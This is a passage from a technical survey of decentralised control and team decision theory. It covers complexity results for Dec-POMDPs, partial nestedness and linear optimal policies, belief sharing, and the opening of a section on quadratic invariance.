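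In practice, an observation usually narrows down what the other member can have seen. Tsitsiklis and Athans counted how many of the other member's observations can occur together with a given one. If the count is 1 for either member, that member knows what the other saw, and the problem is easy. It is also easy if the count is at most 2 for both, because the possible pairs then form paths and loops that an algorithm can follow. But it is already NP-complete when one member has three decisions and a count of 3 while the other has two decisions and a count of 2.

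A more useful easy case is one where both members measure the same quantity with bounded error. Suppose their observations are whole numbers from 1 to n that never differ by more than a fixed D. An algorithm can then process the observations in increasing order and keep track of only the decisions for the last few, because earlier observations share no table entry with those still to come. Its running time is polynomial in n but exponential in D.

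Minimising a cost is harder than finding acceptable decisions. In decentralised detection, two sensors each send one bit to a centre, which accepts a hypothesis only if both bits are 1. If the measurements are independent given the true hypothesis, each sensor need only compare a likelihood ratio with a threshold. A sensor with 20 possible measurements has 21 such rules, so there are 441 pairs to compare. Without independence there can be 2⁴⁰ pairs, about a trillion, and Tsitsiklis and Athans proved the problem NP-complete, even if someone who saw both measurements would never make a mistake. Minimising the expected cost is therefore NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP) for two members with two decisions each, even if all costs are 0 or 1.

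No action affects any observation in these teams, so signalling cannot cause the difficulty. Tsitsiklis and Athans attribute the difficulty to the lack of a simple way to tell whether a person-by-person optimum is also the team optimum outside convex problems.

### The discrete Witsenhausen problem

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) proved in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* that a discrete version of Witsenhausen's problem is NP-complete. In this version, the state, the noise and both actions are integers, and the state and noise can have any given finite distributions.

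Their proof converts a matching puzzle into a control problem. The puzzle is to divide a collection of three-element sets into three families so that sets in the same family never overlap and the first family covers every element. In the control problem, each set becomes three possible values of the state. The penalty for leaving any state uncorrected is so high that the second controller must always cancel it exactly, which it can do only if no two states produce the same reading.

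Given the noise values, this restriction forces the first controller to shift the three states of a set by the same amount and overlapping sets by different amounts. The remaining budget for effort allows only shifts of −1, 0 and 1, and requires enough shifts of 0 to cover every element. The three shifts therefore correspond to the three families, and a pair of policies within the budget exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

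Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that continuous team problems are also hard, although a continuous problem can be easier than its discrete version, as linear programming is easier than integer programming. They considered two members with observations and decisions between 0 and 1, and a cost that never changes faster than its arguments. With a single controller, smooth problems of this kind can be solved on a grid to accuracy ε in time polynomial in 1/ε. For the team, an algorithm with such a guarantee exists only if P = NP. If P ≠ NP, every such algorithm fails on the same single cost function.

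The result does not cover Witsenhausen's own Gaussian version, because the proof relies on choosing the distributions freely. The result is therefore compatible with Lu and Li's formula for the linear region.

### How the number of policies grows

The earlier count of 2⁶² policies over five steps assumed that a member observes before its first action. If it acts first instead, again with two actions and two possible observations, it can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵀ⁻¹ = 2ᵀ − 1 histories over T steps, so it has 2^(2ᵀ − 1) deterministic policies.

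| Steps | Histories | Policies for one member | Pairs of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | about 1.1 billion |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Each policy is a tree with an action at every node and a branch for every observation. A tree for T + 1 steps consists of a first action and one T-step tree for each observation, so with two actions and two observations, N trees become 2N² at the next step. The number of trees therefore grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. A single controller with the same observations has as many policies, but it can use its belief to avoid comparing them one by one.

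### The tiling proof

Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that a team has no comparable shortcut in general. Even with two members, solving a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions, here joint policies, may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. With one controller, the same problem is P-complete if the controller sees the state (an MDP) and PSPACE-complete if it does not (a POMDP). PSPACE is the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory.

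P and NEXP are provably different, so NEXP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm whether or not P equals NP. The known exact methods take doubly exponential time in the worst case. No algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon instance, because, as Bernstein and colleagues note, none can do so even for POMDPs.

Their original proof, from 2000, uses a tiling puzzle. The puzzle gives a few types of square tile, rules about which types may lie side by side or one above the other, and the size n of a square board. The task is to decide whether one can fill the board without breaking a rule, starting with a given tile in the corner. Since n takes only about log n digits to write, a short description can specify an enormous board.

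The corresponding team works like an interrogation in separate rooms:

1. The environment picks two squares at random, one bit at a time. Member 1 sees only the bits of the first square and member 2 only those of the second.
2. Each member names a tile for its own square.
3. The reward is −1 if the answers break a rule, and 0 otherwise. If both members got the same square, they must name the same tile. If the squares are neighbours, the tiles must fit.

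Neither member knows which square the other was asked about, so both must answer from one complete tiling agreed in advance. The team can earn an expected reward of 0 exactly when a valid tiling exists. A single controller that saw both squares would only need to choose two tiles that fit each other, and could choose differently each time.

With n = 1,024, the environment reveals 40 bits in all, but each member's policy has to specify a tile for more than a million squares. The state records only how the two squares are related, because storing the squares themselves would take too many states. Simple machines can work out this relation as the bits arrive. For example, a machine that reads two numbers from the lowest bit only has to keep track of the carry to check that one is one larger than the other.

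In this first version, the relation between the squares is hidden from both members. The 2002 proof changes this so that the members' combined observations always reveal the state. The team now names its tiles first and then repeats the positions of its squares bit by bit, so the environment can compute the relation after the answers are fixed. To deter false reports, the environment stores one random bit of each position and shows it only to the other member. A member that misreports any bit risks a reward of −1, and any such risk pushes the expected reward below 0.

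The 2000 construction also shows that a problem can be NEXP-hard without signalling. The members' actions never change the state or anyone's observations, so the team is static and therefore partially nested. Written out as a full table, the problem would be a one-decision problem like those of Tsitsiklis and Athans, with about a million observations per member. The Dec-POMDP compresses that table into relatively few states, and complexity is measured relative to the compressed size.

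The tiling proof leaves open whether a nearly optimal policy is easy to find. If the best tiling of the 1,024 × 1,024 board breaks a single rule between two neighbours, only one of the 2⁴⁰ pairs of squares the environment can check reveals the error. The expected reward is then about −10⁻¹², which is practically 0. Rabinovich and colleagues proved in 2003 that approximating the optimum is also NEXP-hard, as Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) report in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*. Allowing the members to talk does not remove the difficulty either. Liu, You and Zhang (2026) show in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* that learning what to communicate is intractable in general under nonclassical information structures.

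### Members that share only a reward

These results concern teams in which anything may depend on anything else. Real members often have little to do with one another, and several models make this precise. Goldman and Zilberstein split the state into one part per member, s = (s₁, s₂), and define two conditions. Transition independence means that each part evolves under its own member's actions alone:

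P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂).

Observation independence means that what a member observes depends only on its own part of the state and its own action. One example is two rovers trying to meet on a grid. Each knows its own position but cannot see the other, and only the reward for meeting connects them. The transitions would no longer be independent if both rovers could push the same boulder, and the observations would no longer be independent if one rover's torch could light up the other's surroundings.

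Goldman and Zilberstein proved that the problem for a team with both properties is NP-complete if the members' observations together reveal the state. Each member then sees its own part of the state exactly. It can also ignore its past, because what happens to one rover gives no information about the other. A policy therefore needs only an action for each local state and time. With two local states, two actions and five steps, a member has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such policies, compared with 2⁶² if it had to consider its whole history. These policies are short enough to write down and check in polynomial time, but finding the best pair can still be hard because the shared reward can encode a one-decision team problem.

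The complexity falls further if the reward is simple. When the rovers have a single meeting place and every move reduces the reward by the same amount, each can take its own quickest route, and the problem is in P. With several meeting places, the problem stays in P only if a rover never gains by changing its destination on the way.

Noisy observations remove much of this benefit. If a rover is unsure of its own position, its problem is a POMDP even when the other rover is irrelevant, so the team problem is at least PSPACE-hard. Goldman and Zilberstein conjectured that the optimal policy in this case depends on the entire sequence of observations, and left open whether the complexity is below NEXP.

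In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein tested how much team members can interact before the NP result no longer holds. In all cases below, each member sees its own local state exactly.

| What connects the members | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | P |
| A shared reward | NP-complete |
| A few events, at most about log \|S\| | in NP |
| Events in proportion to \|S\| | NEXP-complete |
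| Choices that limit the other's available actions | NEXP-complete |

Here |S| is the number of states. An event is something one member does that changes the outcome of certain actions by the other, such as finishing a task that the other has to build on. Earlier work gave an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the number of these dependencies, which is manageable when there are only logarithmically many. The last row covers two people who act independently except that they share one rowboat. If one takes it across the river, the other can no longer use it. In both NEXP-complete cases, each member's reward depends only on its own state and action, yet the interaction is enough to encode the tiling puzzle.

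Allen and Zilberstein also proved that the problem is still NEXP-complete when rewards are separate but transitions and observations are not independent. The corridor of heated rooms belongs to this class because its cost is a sum over rooms but heat leaks between them. Membership does not make the corridor itself NEXP-hard, because the hardness proof requires transitions designed to encode a puzzle, whereas the corridor's heat flow is linear and the same everywhere.

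### Networks of shared rewards

When a team has many members, it also matters which of them share a reward. In 2005, Ranjit Nair and colleagues introduced the network-distributed POMDP, in which transitions and observations are independent and the reward is a sum over small groups of members. Their main example is a network of sensors, where two neighbouring sensors must point at a target at the same time to locate it. The target moves by itself, so the model also allows a part of the state that affects the members but that they cannot influence.

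The total value is then a sum over groups, and each term depends only on the policies of that group's members. Nair and colleagues called this locality of interaction. To improve its policy, a sensor needs to know its neighbours' policies but not those of sensors farther away.

This makes large networks manageable if their members have few policies. Suppose 20 sensors stand in a row, each has 128 possible policies over three steps, and only adjacent sensors share a reward. The team has 128²⁰, or about 10⁴², joint policies, but one can find the best by evaluating the 128² policy pairs for each of the 19 links, about 311,000 evaluations in all, and combining the results from one end of the row to the other. The first sensor's best policy depends only on the second's, so a table with one entry for each of the second sensor's 128 policies summarises the first sensor. A similar table then summarises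 the first two sensors for the third, and the process continues along the row. In a grid, each table must cover a whole row of sensors, so its size grows exponentially with the row's length.

The horizon remains an obstacle, since a single link has 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies at five steps. The tiling team from 2000 is a network-distributed POMDP with two members and one link, because no member's actions affect its state. The model is therefore NEXP-hard even in the smallest network, and it helps only with growth in the number of members.

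Locality of interaction is lost if members can affect one another's states. Suppose pointing one sensor drains a battery it shares with the next sensor. The reward on a link then also depends on the policy of the sensor beyond it, which may depend on the one beyond that. Leakage has the same effect in the corridor, where after k steps the cost in one room depends on the policies of controllers up to k rooms away.

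### Summarising others by their influence

Influence-based abstraction allows members to affect one another's states, but tracks only the effects. Stefan Witwicki and Edmund Durfee developed it in 2010 for planning in weakly connected teams, and Frans Oliehoek and colleagues later extended it to more general models. If rover 1 has to clear a path for rover 2, then rover 2 needs only the probability that the path becomes clear at each time, not rover 1's whole policy. Many policies lead to the same probabilities, so the team can search over possible influences instead of policies.

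More generally, the influence on a member is the probability distribution of whatever enters its local surroundings from outside, given its local history. The member can use this distribution to compute an exact best response in a small model that leaves out the rest of the system.

The saving is large when the effects run in one direction and concern a few events. Describing the cleared path over ten steps takes about ten probabilities. But if rover 1 also reacts to rover 2, those probabilities depend on rover 2's past, and with two possible local events per step, there are 1,024 histories to distinguish after ten steps. In the worst case, the influence is as complex as the policies it replaces, as the result on event dependencies implies.

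In the corridor, the influence on a room is the heat arriving from its two neighbours. The distribution of this heat depends on the room's entire past, because the neighbours react to heat they received earlier. An exact description of the distribution therefore grows over time, and a short description has to rely on distant effects being weak.

### Many learners with separate dynamics

Jordan and Kamgarpour (May 2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, study players whose transitions and noisy observations are independent, but whose rewards may depend on everyone's states and actions. The players may have different rewards, provided that one common function tracks how each player's reward changes when that player alone changes its state or action. A team satisfies this condition automatically. Each player learns from its own observations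 and actions, without communication.

To avoid relying on an ever-growing history, Jordan and Kamgarpour assume filter stability. This means that when two different beliefs about the state are updated after the same action and observation, the distance between them shrinks to at most 1 − ρ times its previous value, for some fixed ρ > 0. If ρ = 1/2, seven updates reduce any initial disagreement to less than 1 per cent of its original size, so a player can base its actions on a short window of recent events. A window of seven observations and the six actions between them has 2¹³ = 8,192 possible contents if each is binary.

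Under this assumption, and a further one about how often the players encounter the possible windows, the running time and the number of samples are quasi-polynomial, growing slightly faster than a polynomial because the window must lengthen as the required accuracy rises. They do not grow exponentially with the number of players. The algorithm converged in simulations of a shared radio channel and a cooperative grid world, and longer windows gave a more accurate equilibrium.

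The guarantee is for an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain much by changing only its own policy. For a team, this is approximate person-by-person optimality, which can be far from the team optimum, so the result does not contradict the hardness of finding the best joint policy. Jordan and Kamgarpour's theorem also requires fully separate dynamics, so it does not apply to the corridor, however small the leakage.

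### Typical problems and current solvers

A hardness proof shows that a class contains some difficult instances, which may be unlike any that engineers meet. Allen and Zilberstein note that specialised methods have solved interesting problems with event dependencies and limited action sets in reasonable time, even though both classes are NEXP-complete. A theory of average difficulty would be more informative, but it is unclear what an average planning problem is.

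Because it is hard to decide whether a team can manage without messages, Tsitsiklis and Athans concluded that it may be better to let the members exchange some that are not strictly necessary. The extra messages could avoid a great deal of computation beforehand, though they would not improve the decisions.

Exact solvers try to avoid most of the doubly exponential search. Eric Hansen and colleagues introduced one such method in 2004. It builds policy trees backwards from the last step and discards any tree that is never the best choice, whatever the state and the other members' trees. If only 20 of the 128 three-step trees remain, the next step produces 2 × 20² = 800 trees instead of 32,768. In bad cases the method discards few trees, and their number still grows doubly exponentially.

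Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, describe two leading near-optimal methods, FB-HSVI and PF-MAA*. FB-HSVI works on the designer's dynamic programme, grouping histories and keeping only a sliding window of recent events. PF-MAA* follows a similar outline. Both can use only short windows, because the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable.

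Sinha and colleagues instead give each member a fixed number of memory states and improve one member's policy at a time. Each run takes time polynomial in the size of the model but guarantees only a local optimum. They illustrate the risk with two members who choose between A and B. The reward is 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if they differ. If each starts by choosing A with probability 0.9, a member's expected reward is 0.8 for choosing A and −8.4 for choosing B, so both settle on A.

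Their remedy is to begin with an objective that gives extra weight to high rewards, replacing the expected reward E[X] with (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)], where λ > 0. With λ = 1, the first member values A at about 1.9 and B at about 3.7, so it switches to B, and the second member follows. The algorithm then gradually lowers λ until it maximises the ordinary expected reward. It also changes policies in small steps so that it does not rule out any action too early. On several standard test problems it performed as well as the near-optimal solvers, and adding memory states improved the results.

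## Partial nestedness: knowing what those who affect you knew

Partial nestedness removes the reason for signalling. A member who already knows everything another member knew when acting learns nothing new from that action. Ho and Chu introduced the condition in 1972 and proved that it guarantees a linear optimal policy for LQG teams.

### The definition

Ho and Chu collect all the uncertainty in a Gaussian vector ξ. Member i's information is

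zᵢ = Hᵢξ + Σⱼ Dᵢⱼuⱼ,

where Hᵢ and Dᵢⱼ are matrices that the whole team knows. Member j precedes member i, written j ≺ i, if Dᵢⱼ is not zero or if a series of such direct effects leads from j to i. The definition assumes that influence never runs in a loop, as Rotkowitz points out. Neighbouring rooms in a corridor do affect each other, so there each controller has to count as a separate member at each time.

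The information field Zᵢ is the collection of events that member i can always confirm or rule out from zᵢ. In the three-state team, member 1 knows only whether the state is ω₁, so its field consists of {ω₁}, {ω₂, ω₃}, the empty set and the set of all three states. The field of a member that could tell all three states apart would contain all eight subsets, including these four.

An information structure is partially nested if

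j ≺ i implies Zⱼ ⊆ Zᵢ, for all members i and j and all policies.

The condition covers all policies because zᵢ contains earlier actions, so the events zᵢ reveals depend on how earlier members chose those actions. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) gives an equivalent condition that some fixed function recovers zⱼ from zᵢ whenever j's action affects zᵢ.

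### Radner's theorem for static teams

The main theorem builds on a result that Roy Radner published in 1962 for static LQG teams, where zᵢ = Hᵢξ. The team minimises

J = E[½uᵀQu + uᵀSξ + uᵀc],

where u lists all the actions and Q is positive definite, so that uᵀQu is positive unless every action is zero. The proof, as Ho and Chu present it, has three steps.

1. **Convexity.** Move the policies from γ to γ + εδ, for any change δ. No action affects an observation, so J is a quadratic function of ε with second derivative E[δᵀQδ] > 0. J is therefore strictly convex. It has at most one minimum, and policies that make all its first derivatives zero attain it.
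2. **Stationarity.** The derivative with respect to member i's policy is zero when, for every value of zᵢ,
 Qᵢᵢγᵢ(zᵢ) + Σ_{j≠i} Qᵢⱼ E[γⱼ(zⱼ) | zᵢ] + Sᵢ E[ξ | zᵢ] + cᵢ = 0.
 Member i has to average over what the others may have seen.
3. **An affine solution.** Try γᵢ(zᵢ) = Aᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, a linear policy plus a constant. For jointly Gaussian variables, E[zⱼ | zᵢ] and E[ξ | zᵢ] are linear in zᵢ, so every term in the equation is affine. Matching coefficients gives b = −Q⁻¹c and, with X the covariance matrix of ξ,
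 Σⱼ QᵢⱼAⱼHⱼXHᵢᵀ = −SᵢXHᵢᵀ for every i.
 These linear equations have exactly one solution.

Suppose, for example, that two heaters serve one room, whose temperature is off by x, with variance 1. Each controller has its own thermometer, yᵢ = x + vᵢ, with independent noise of variance 1, and the cost is (x + u₁ + u₂)² + u₁² + u₂². The stationarity condition for controller 1 is

2u₁ + E[u₂ | y₁] + E[x | y₁] = 0.

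Both E[x | y₁] and E[y₂ | y₁] equal y₁/2. If both controllers use uᵢ = −a yᵢ, the condition becomes 2a + a/2 = 1/2, so a = 0.2 and the expected cost is 0.6. If each controller ignored the other's heater, both would use a = 0.25 and the expected cost would be 0.625. If they shared their readings, they could reduce the expected cost to about 0.556.

### Subtracting what earlier members did

The convexity step fails in a dynamic team because changing one member's policy alters what others observe. Ho and Chu showed how to undo that effect when the information structure is partially nested.

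Members with no predecessors already have static information. Consider a member i that only these members precede. It knows their information zⱼ and the policies γⱼ that the team agreed on, so it can compute their actions and subtract the effects:

ẑᵢ = zᵢ − Σⱼ Dᵢⱼγⱼ(zⱼ) = Hᵢξ.

It can also add the effects back, so zᵢ and ẑᵢ contain the same information. The same step then works for each later member in turn. Every policy that uses zᵢ corresponds to one that uses ẑᵢ and always takes the same action, so the two policies have the same cost.

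Radner's theorem now applies to the static team with information ẑᵢ, so a unique affine optimum exists. The optimal policy is still affine when expressed in terms of zᵢ, because each action that member i subtracted was an affine function of zⱼ, which member i can obtain linearly from zᵢ.

The subtraction makes the search convex, even for a single controller. Suppose x₂ = x₁ + u₁ and x₃ = x₂ + u₂, and the aim is to make x₃² small. With policies u₁ = a x₁ and u₂ = b x₂, the final state is x₃ = (1 + a)(1 + b)x₁. Both (a, b) = (−1, 1) and (1, −1) make x₃ zero, but their average, (0, 0), leaves it at x₁, so x₃² is not convex in a and b. If the second policy instead uses the original state, u₂ = b′x₁, then x₃ = (1 + a + b′)x₁ and x₃² is convex in a and b′.

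The argument requires deterministic policies, because if member j randomised, its information would no longer determine its action. Yüksel and Saldi (2017) prove in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures, and Optimal Solutions* that private randomness never lowers a team's optimal cost, so teams can accept this restriction without loss. Opponents in a game may need to randomise, and Ho and Chu warn that the reduction can then fail.

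A single controller with perfect memory is a special case, which explains why its optimal LQG policy is linear. The noises may be correlated over time in any way, provided they are jointly Gaussian. Ho and Chu also apply the theorem to a hierarchy in which information passes down a chain of command and members on the same level do not need to communicate with one another.

### The chain when messages keep up with heat

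If two coupled systems share all their readings after one step, the structure is partially nested. Ho and Chu noticed that when a third system affects the first only through the second, the third's readings can reach the first after two steps and the structure is still partially nested. The same reasoning applies to a chain of any length.

Let d(i, j) = |i − j| be the distance between rooms i and j. An action in room j at time s cannot affect the thermometer in room k before time s + d(j, k), or before s + 1 in room j itself. Suppose all controllers pass on everything they know, and messages travel one room per step. Controller i then knows at time t

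Iᵢ(t) = {yₖ(r) : r ≤ t − d(i, k)}.

The list can omit actions, since controllers can work them out from the readings and the agreed policies.

Now suppose that controller j's action at time s affects some reading yₖ(r) in Iᵢ(t). The heat needed at least d(j, k) steps to reach room k, and the message needed d(k, i) steps to reach controller i. By the triangle inequality,

t − s ≥ d(j, k) + d(k, i) ≥ d(j, i).

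Partial nestedness requires controller i to know every reading that controller j knew at time s. Let yₗ(q) be one of them, so that q ≤ s − d(j, l). Using the triangle inequality again,

q ≤ t − d(i, j) − d(j, l) ≤ t − d(i, l).

The reading yₗ(q) therefore belongs to Iᵢ(t), so the information structure is partially nested. With Gaussian noise and a positive price of heating, the corridor problem has a unique optimal control law, which is linear.

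This argument works on any network, not just a row of rooms, where messages take the shortest route and travel at least as fast as influence. Mahajan and colleagues give a test for how fast influence travels in the linear state-space model. Controller j can affect controller i's readings after l + 1 steps if CᵢAˡBⱼ is not zero. Comparing the delays of messages and influence also matters in the search for linear controllers, the subject of quadratic invariance.

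If messages take two steps per room, the condition fails. Controller 1 bases its first action on y₁(1), and the heat from that action affects y₂(2), but y₁(1) does not reach controller 2 until time 3. At time 2, controller 2 therefore has a reading that depends on information it lacks, and controller 1 may gain by signalling. At a distance of k rooms, the heat arrives k steps before the message. The theorem no longer guarantees that a linear policy is optimal, though one still might be.

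### Solving the linear equations

Fast messages make the optimal policy linear, but the system of equations for its coefficients can still be very large. In a corridor of 20 rooms over 100 steps, the policy has almost 1.8 million coefficients if each controller has one for every reading that has reached it. The warning by You and Zhang about the size of the convex reformulation applies here.

*Optimal Control and Estimation of Partially Nested Interconnected Systems* (Gattami and Mitter, 2012) gives a much smaller solution for systems on a graph when each controller observes its own system's state exactly. The graph's adjacency matrix 𝒜 has a nonzero entry wherever one system directly affects another. Controller i may use system j's state from s steps ago only if the corresponding entry of 𝒜ˢ is nonzero, so information travels through the graph at the same speed as the systems' effects on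 one another.

Gattami and Mitter show that if the disturbances in different systems are uncorrelated, the control problem is equivalent to an estimation problem that splits into a separate problem for each system. A Kalman filter, the standard recursion for updating a Gaussian belief, solves each one. Correlated disturbances couple the estimators, and the solution then needs a Riccati equation for the whole team. This control result doesn't apply to the chain, even with fast messages, because its thermometers are noisy.

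### Witsenhausen's problem with extra information

Witsenhausen's problem becomes partially nested if the second controller also learns X₀. It can then compute U₁ = γ₁(X₀) and subtract it from its reading, which leaves the static observation X₀ + N. The cost is strictly convex in the two actions, so the linear, zero-cost policies noted earlier, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = X₀, are the unique optimum.

It is not enough for the second controller to learn U₁ instead of X₀. The first controller could then choose U₁ = εX₀ for a tiny ε, and the second could divide by ε to recover the state exactly. The cost would be k²ε²σ², or 0.0001 for ε = 0.01 in the usual test case. Smaller values of ε bring the cost as close to zero as desired, but at ε = 0 the second controller learns nothing about X₀ from U₁, so the team has no optimal policy.

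Researchers in the 1970s studied this arrangement, called control sharing, in more general systems. Yüksel explains in *Stochastic Nestedness and Information Analysis of Tractability in Decentralized Control* that a controller can encode a reading in the later decimal places of its action. For example, one that has read 20.47 and wants to apply 3.1 could apply 3.1002047. This barely changes the action, but even tiny noise in the channel destroys the message.

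### The cost of exact sharing

Partial nestedness requires a lot of communication. In the corridor, the link between rooms i and i + 1 has to carry i new readings in one direction and m − i in the other at every step. With 20 rooms, each link carries 20 readings per step, and the 19 links together carry 380. The readings must also arrive without error, but no practical channel can send a real number exactly in finite time. This is the main objection in Yüksel's *Stochastic Nestedness and the Belief Sharing Information Pattern* (2009).

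A small error does not necessarily raise the cost much, however. Suppose Witsenhausen's second controller receives X₀ with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.01. The structure is nonclassical again, so the theorem no longer applies. But if the first controller does nothing and the second subtracts the value it received, the cost is 0.0001, and no policy can have a cost below zero.

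### When the missing knowledge would not help

Yüksel also weakened the condition itself. A member does not need to receive information that would be useless to it. Suppose member 1's actions affect what member 2 observes. The structure is stochastically nested if it meets these conditions:

- The variables x₀ ↔ y₂(0) ↔ y₁(0) form a Markov chain. This means that once member 2's first reading is known, member 1's adds no information about the initial state x₀.
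- Member 1's later readings are fixed functions of its first one.
- Member 2 remembers its own readings and knows member 1's actions.

Yüksel proved that LQG teams with this structure have linear optimal policies, even though member 2 may never learn what member 1 observed.

For example, let x₀ have variance 1, and let member 2 read x₀ + v while member 1 reads x₀ + v + v′, where v and v′ are independent with variance 1. Member 1's reading is a noisier copy of member 2's, so seeing it would not reduce member 2's mean squared error of 0.5 in estimating x₀. If the readings instead had independent noises, with variance 2 for member 1 and 1 for member 2, combining them would reduce the error to 0.4, so member 1 would have something worth signalling.

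Member 2 still has to know the actions, because otherwise member 1 might use one action to signal the next. Unlike under control sharing, though, member 1 gains nothing here by encoding a reading in its action.

Partial nestedness is a demanding condition. Witsenhausen's problem fails it because the first controller has a better reading than the second. The chain also fails, since each thermometer has independent noise and a neighbour's reading therefore always adds some information.

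Yüksel and Saldi describe a different case, which one can picture as two rooms joined by a hallway. Each heater warms its own room and the hallway, and both controllers can read the hallway's temperature. Each controller also receives a noisier copy of the other's room reading. The information structure is nonclassical because each controller's action affects the hallway reading that the other sees. But the cost depends only on the room temperatures and the heating, and each controller has the best available reading of its own room. The problem therefore splits into two single-controller problems with linear solutions.

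A conflict of interest can also remove the incentive to signal. Ho and Chu considered two players with exactly opposed objectives in a linear system. Each player remembers its own noisy readings but does not see the other's. This structure is not partially nested, but they argue that the game still has linear optimal policies because neither player wants to inform the other.

### Sharing beliefs instead of readings

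When a team does need to communicate, it may not have to send every reading. Under Yüksel's belief sharing pattern, the members exchange enough information to agree on the probability distribution of the system's state. This shared belief can serve as the state of a dynamic programme, so the team can discard the readings used to form it.

Suppose the state is binary and a sensor produces eight bits, of which seven are pure noise. Sharing the reading takes eight bits, but the resulting belief can take only two values, so one bit is enough. In the extreme case where the readings have nothing to do with the state, the members need to send nothing. *Stochastic Nestedness and the Belief Sharing Information Pattern in Decentralized Control* gives a lower bound on the average number of bits that member 1 must send to member 2 at each step:

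H(new shared belief | previous shared belief, member 2's reading),

where H is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains given what member 2 already has. For readings with discrete values, belief sharing never needs more communication than full sharing.

In the corridor it does not need less either. If P is the covariance matrix of the room temperatures before the new readings and R is that of the thermometer noise, the readings change the mean of the belief by P(P + R)⁻¹ times the difference between the actual and predicted readings. Because P(P + R)⁻¹ is invertible, anyone who knows the old and new beliefs can recover all 20 readings.

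Members can also share their beliefs less often, once every k steps. They then also have to exchange their recent actions and intermediate beliefs, and the complexity of computing their policies grows at least exponentially with k.

### Outside LQG

Without the LQG assumptions, the optimal policy may be nonlinear even if the information structure is classical. For example, the second controller in Witsenhausen's problem estimates a two-valued state with a tanh function. Mahajan and colleagues observe that little is known about partially nested teams outside LQG.

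Ho and Chu's reduction can still work without linear observations or Gaussian noise, as long as there is a way to undo the effects of earlier actions. The reduction doesn't change the cost function, so Yüksel and Saldi conclude that the static team is convex whenever the original cost is convex in the actions. Under mild technical conditions, solving the stationarity equations then gives the optimum. But these equations contain averages of unknown functions, and without Gaussian variables there is usually no simple family of policies to try.

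A numerical method can restrict each member's observations and actions to a finite grid. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* proves that, under regularity conditions, the cost of the resulting policies comes arbitrarily close to the optimal cost of a partially nested team as the grid becomes finer. The finite problem may still be intractable despite partial nestedness, because the one-decision teams that Tsitsiklis and Athans proved NP-complete are all partially nested.

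### Static reduction by a change of measure

Witsenhausen's change of measure, which treats the observations as independent and reweights the cost to compensate, also makes many nonclassical teams static. In his two-controller problem, if the reference distribution for the reading Y is standard normal, with density φ, the method multiplies the cost by

φ(y − x₁)/φ(y) = exp(x₁y − x₁²/2).

The new cost is

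[k²(x₁ − x₀)² + (x₁ − u₂)²] exp(x₁y − x₁²/2).

The method seldom helps with computation because the product is not convex in the actions, even though the bracket is. With k = 0.2 and x₀ = y = u₂ = 0, the product rises from 0 at x₁ = 0 to about 0.76 at x₁ = 1.5, then falls to 0.10 at x₁ = 3. Averaging over the random variables, which could in principle restore convexity, does not do so here, because Witsenhausen's problem is non-convex even among linear policies. Yüksel and Saldi point out that if a team has several reductions of this kind, either all of them are convex or none is, because they preserve the policies and their costs.

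Even proving that an optimum exists can take further work. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, show that although the reduced team's observations are independent, the team can violate the assumptions of their existence theorem for static teams. Under control sharing with continuous actions, the reduction may not be available. The second member observes u₁ exactly, so the observation's distribution given u₁ is concentrated at a single point and has no density.

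Linear policies can still be optimal when the reduction is non-convex. Consider the earlier variant in which the second member estimates X₀, but with a cost on the power of the first member's signal instead of on changing the state. Reversing the signs of both members' linear policies leaves the cost unchanged, but under the average of the two pairs, the first member sends no signal and the second estimates X₀ as zero. The problem is therefore non-convex whenever signalling lowers the cost, yet Yüksel and Saldi note that a linear pair is optimal.

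## Quadratic invariance: when the search for a linear controller is convex

When a team is not partially nested, its best policy may be nonlinear and too hard to find. Engineers often settle for searching for the best linear controller, but local minima can make this search hard too, as in Witsenhausen's problem. In *A Characterization of Convex Problems in Decentralized Control*, Rotkowitz and Lall (2005) gave an algebraic condition, quadratic invariance, under which this search becomes convex.

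### The problem in matrix form

Let w collect all disturbances and sensor noise, u all actions, y all readings, and z everything the team wants to keep small, such as temperature errors and heating effort. For a linear system,

z = P₁₁w + P₁₂u,  y = P₂₁w + Gu,  u = Ky.

The entries of these matrices act on whole signals, so they can include memory and delays. G describes how actions affect readings, and the entry Kᵢⱼ describes how controller i uses reading j. Kᵢⱼ must be zero if controller i never receives that reading, and must contain a delay of three steps if the reading arrives three steps late. The matrices K that respect such limits form a set S. Sums and multiples of matrices in S are also in S, so S is a linear subspace.

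Eliminating u and y leaves the closed loop, the map from disturbances to z:

z = [P₁₁ + P₁₂K(I − GK)⁻¹P₂₁] w.

The task is to find a K in S that stabilises the system and minimises the norm of this map. One choice of norm gives the average cost of an LQG problem, and another gives the worst-case energy. Rotkowitz and Lall's result holds for any norm.

The inverse makes the cost non-convex in K. For example, a single reading y = w + u with the controller u = ky gives y = w/(1 − k), so for w = 1 the cost y² + u² is (1 + k²)/(1 − k)². The cost is 0.5 at k = −1 and 0.82 at k = −9, but at the midpoint, k = −5, it is 0.72, which is above their average of 0.66. The stability requirement can also be non-convex, because the average of two stabilising controllers may fail to stabilise the system, as Furieri, Zheng and colleagues (2019) note in *Sparsity Invariance for Convex Design of Distributed Controllers*.

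### Changing the unknown

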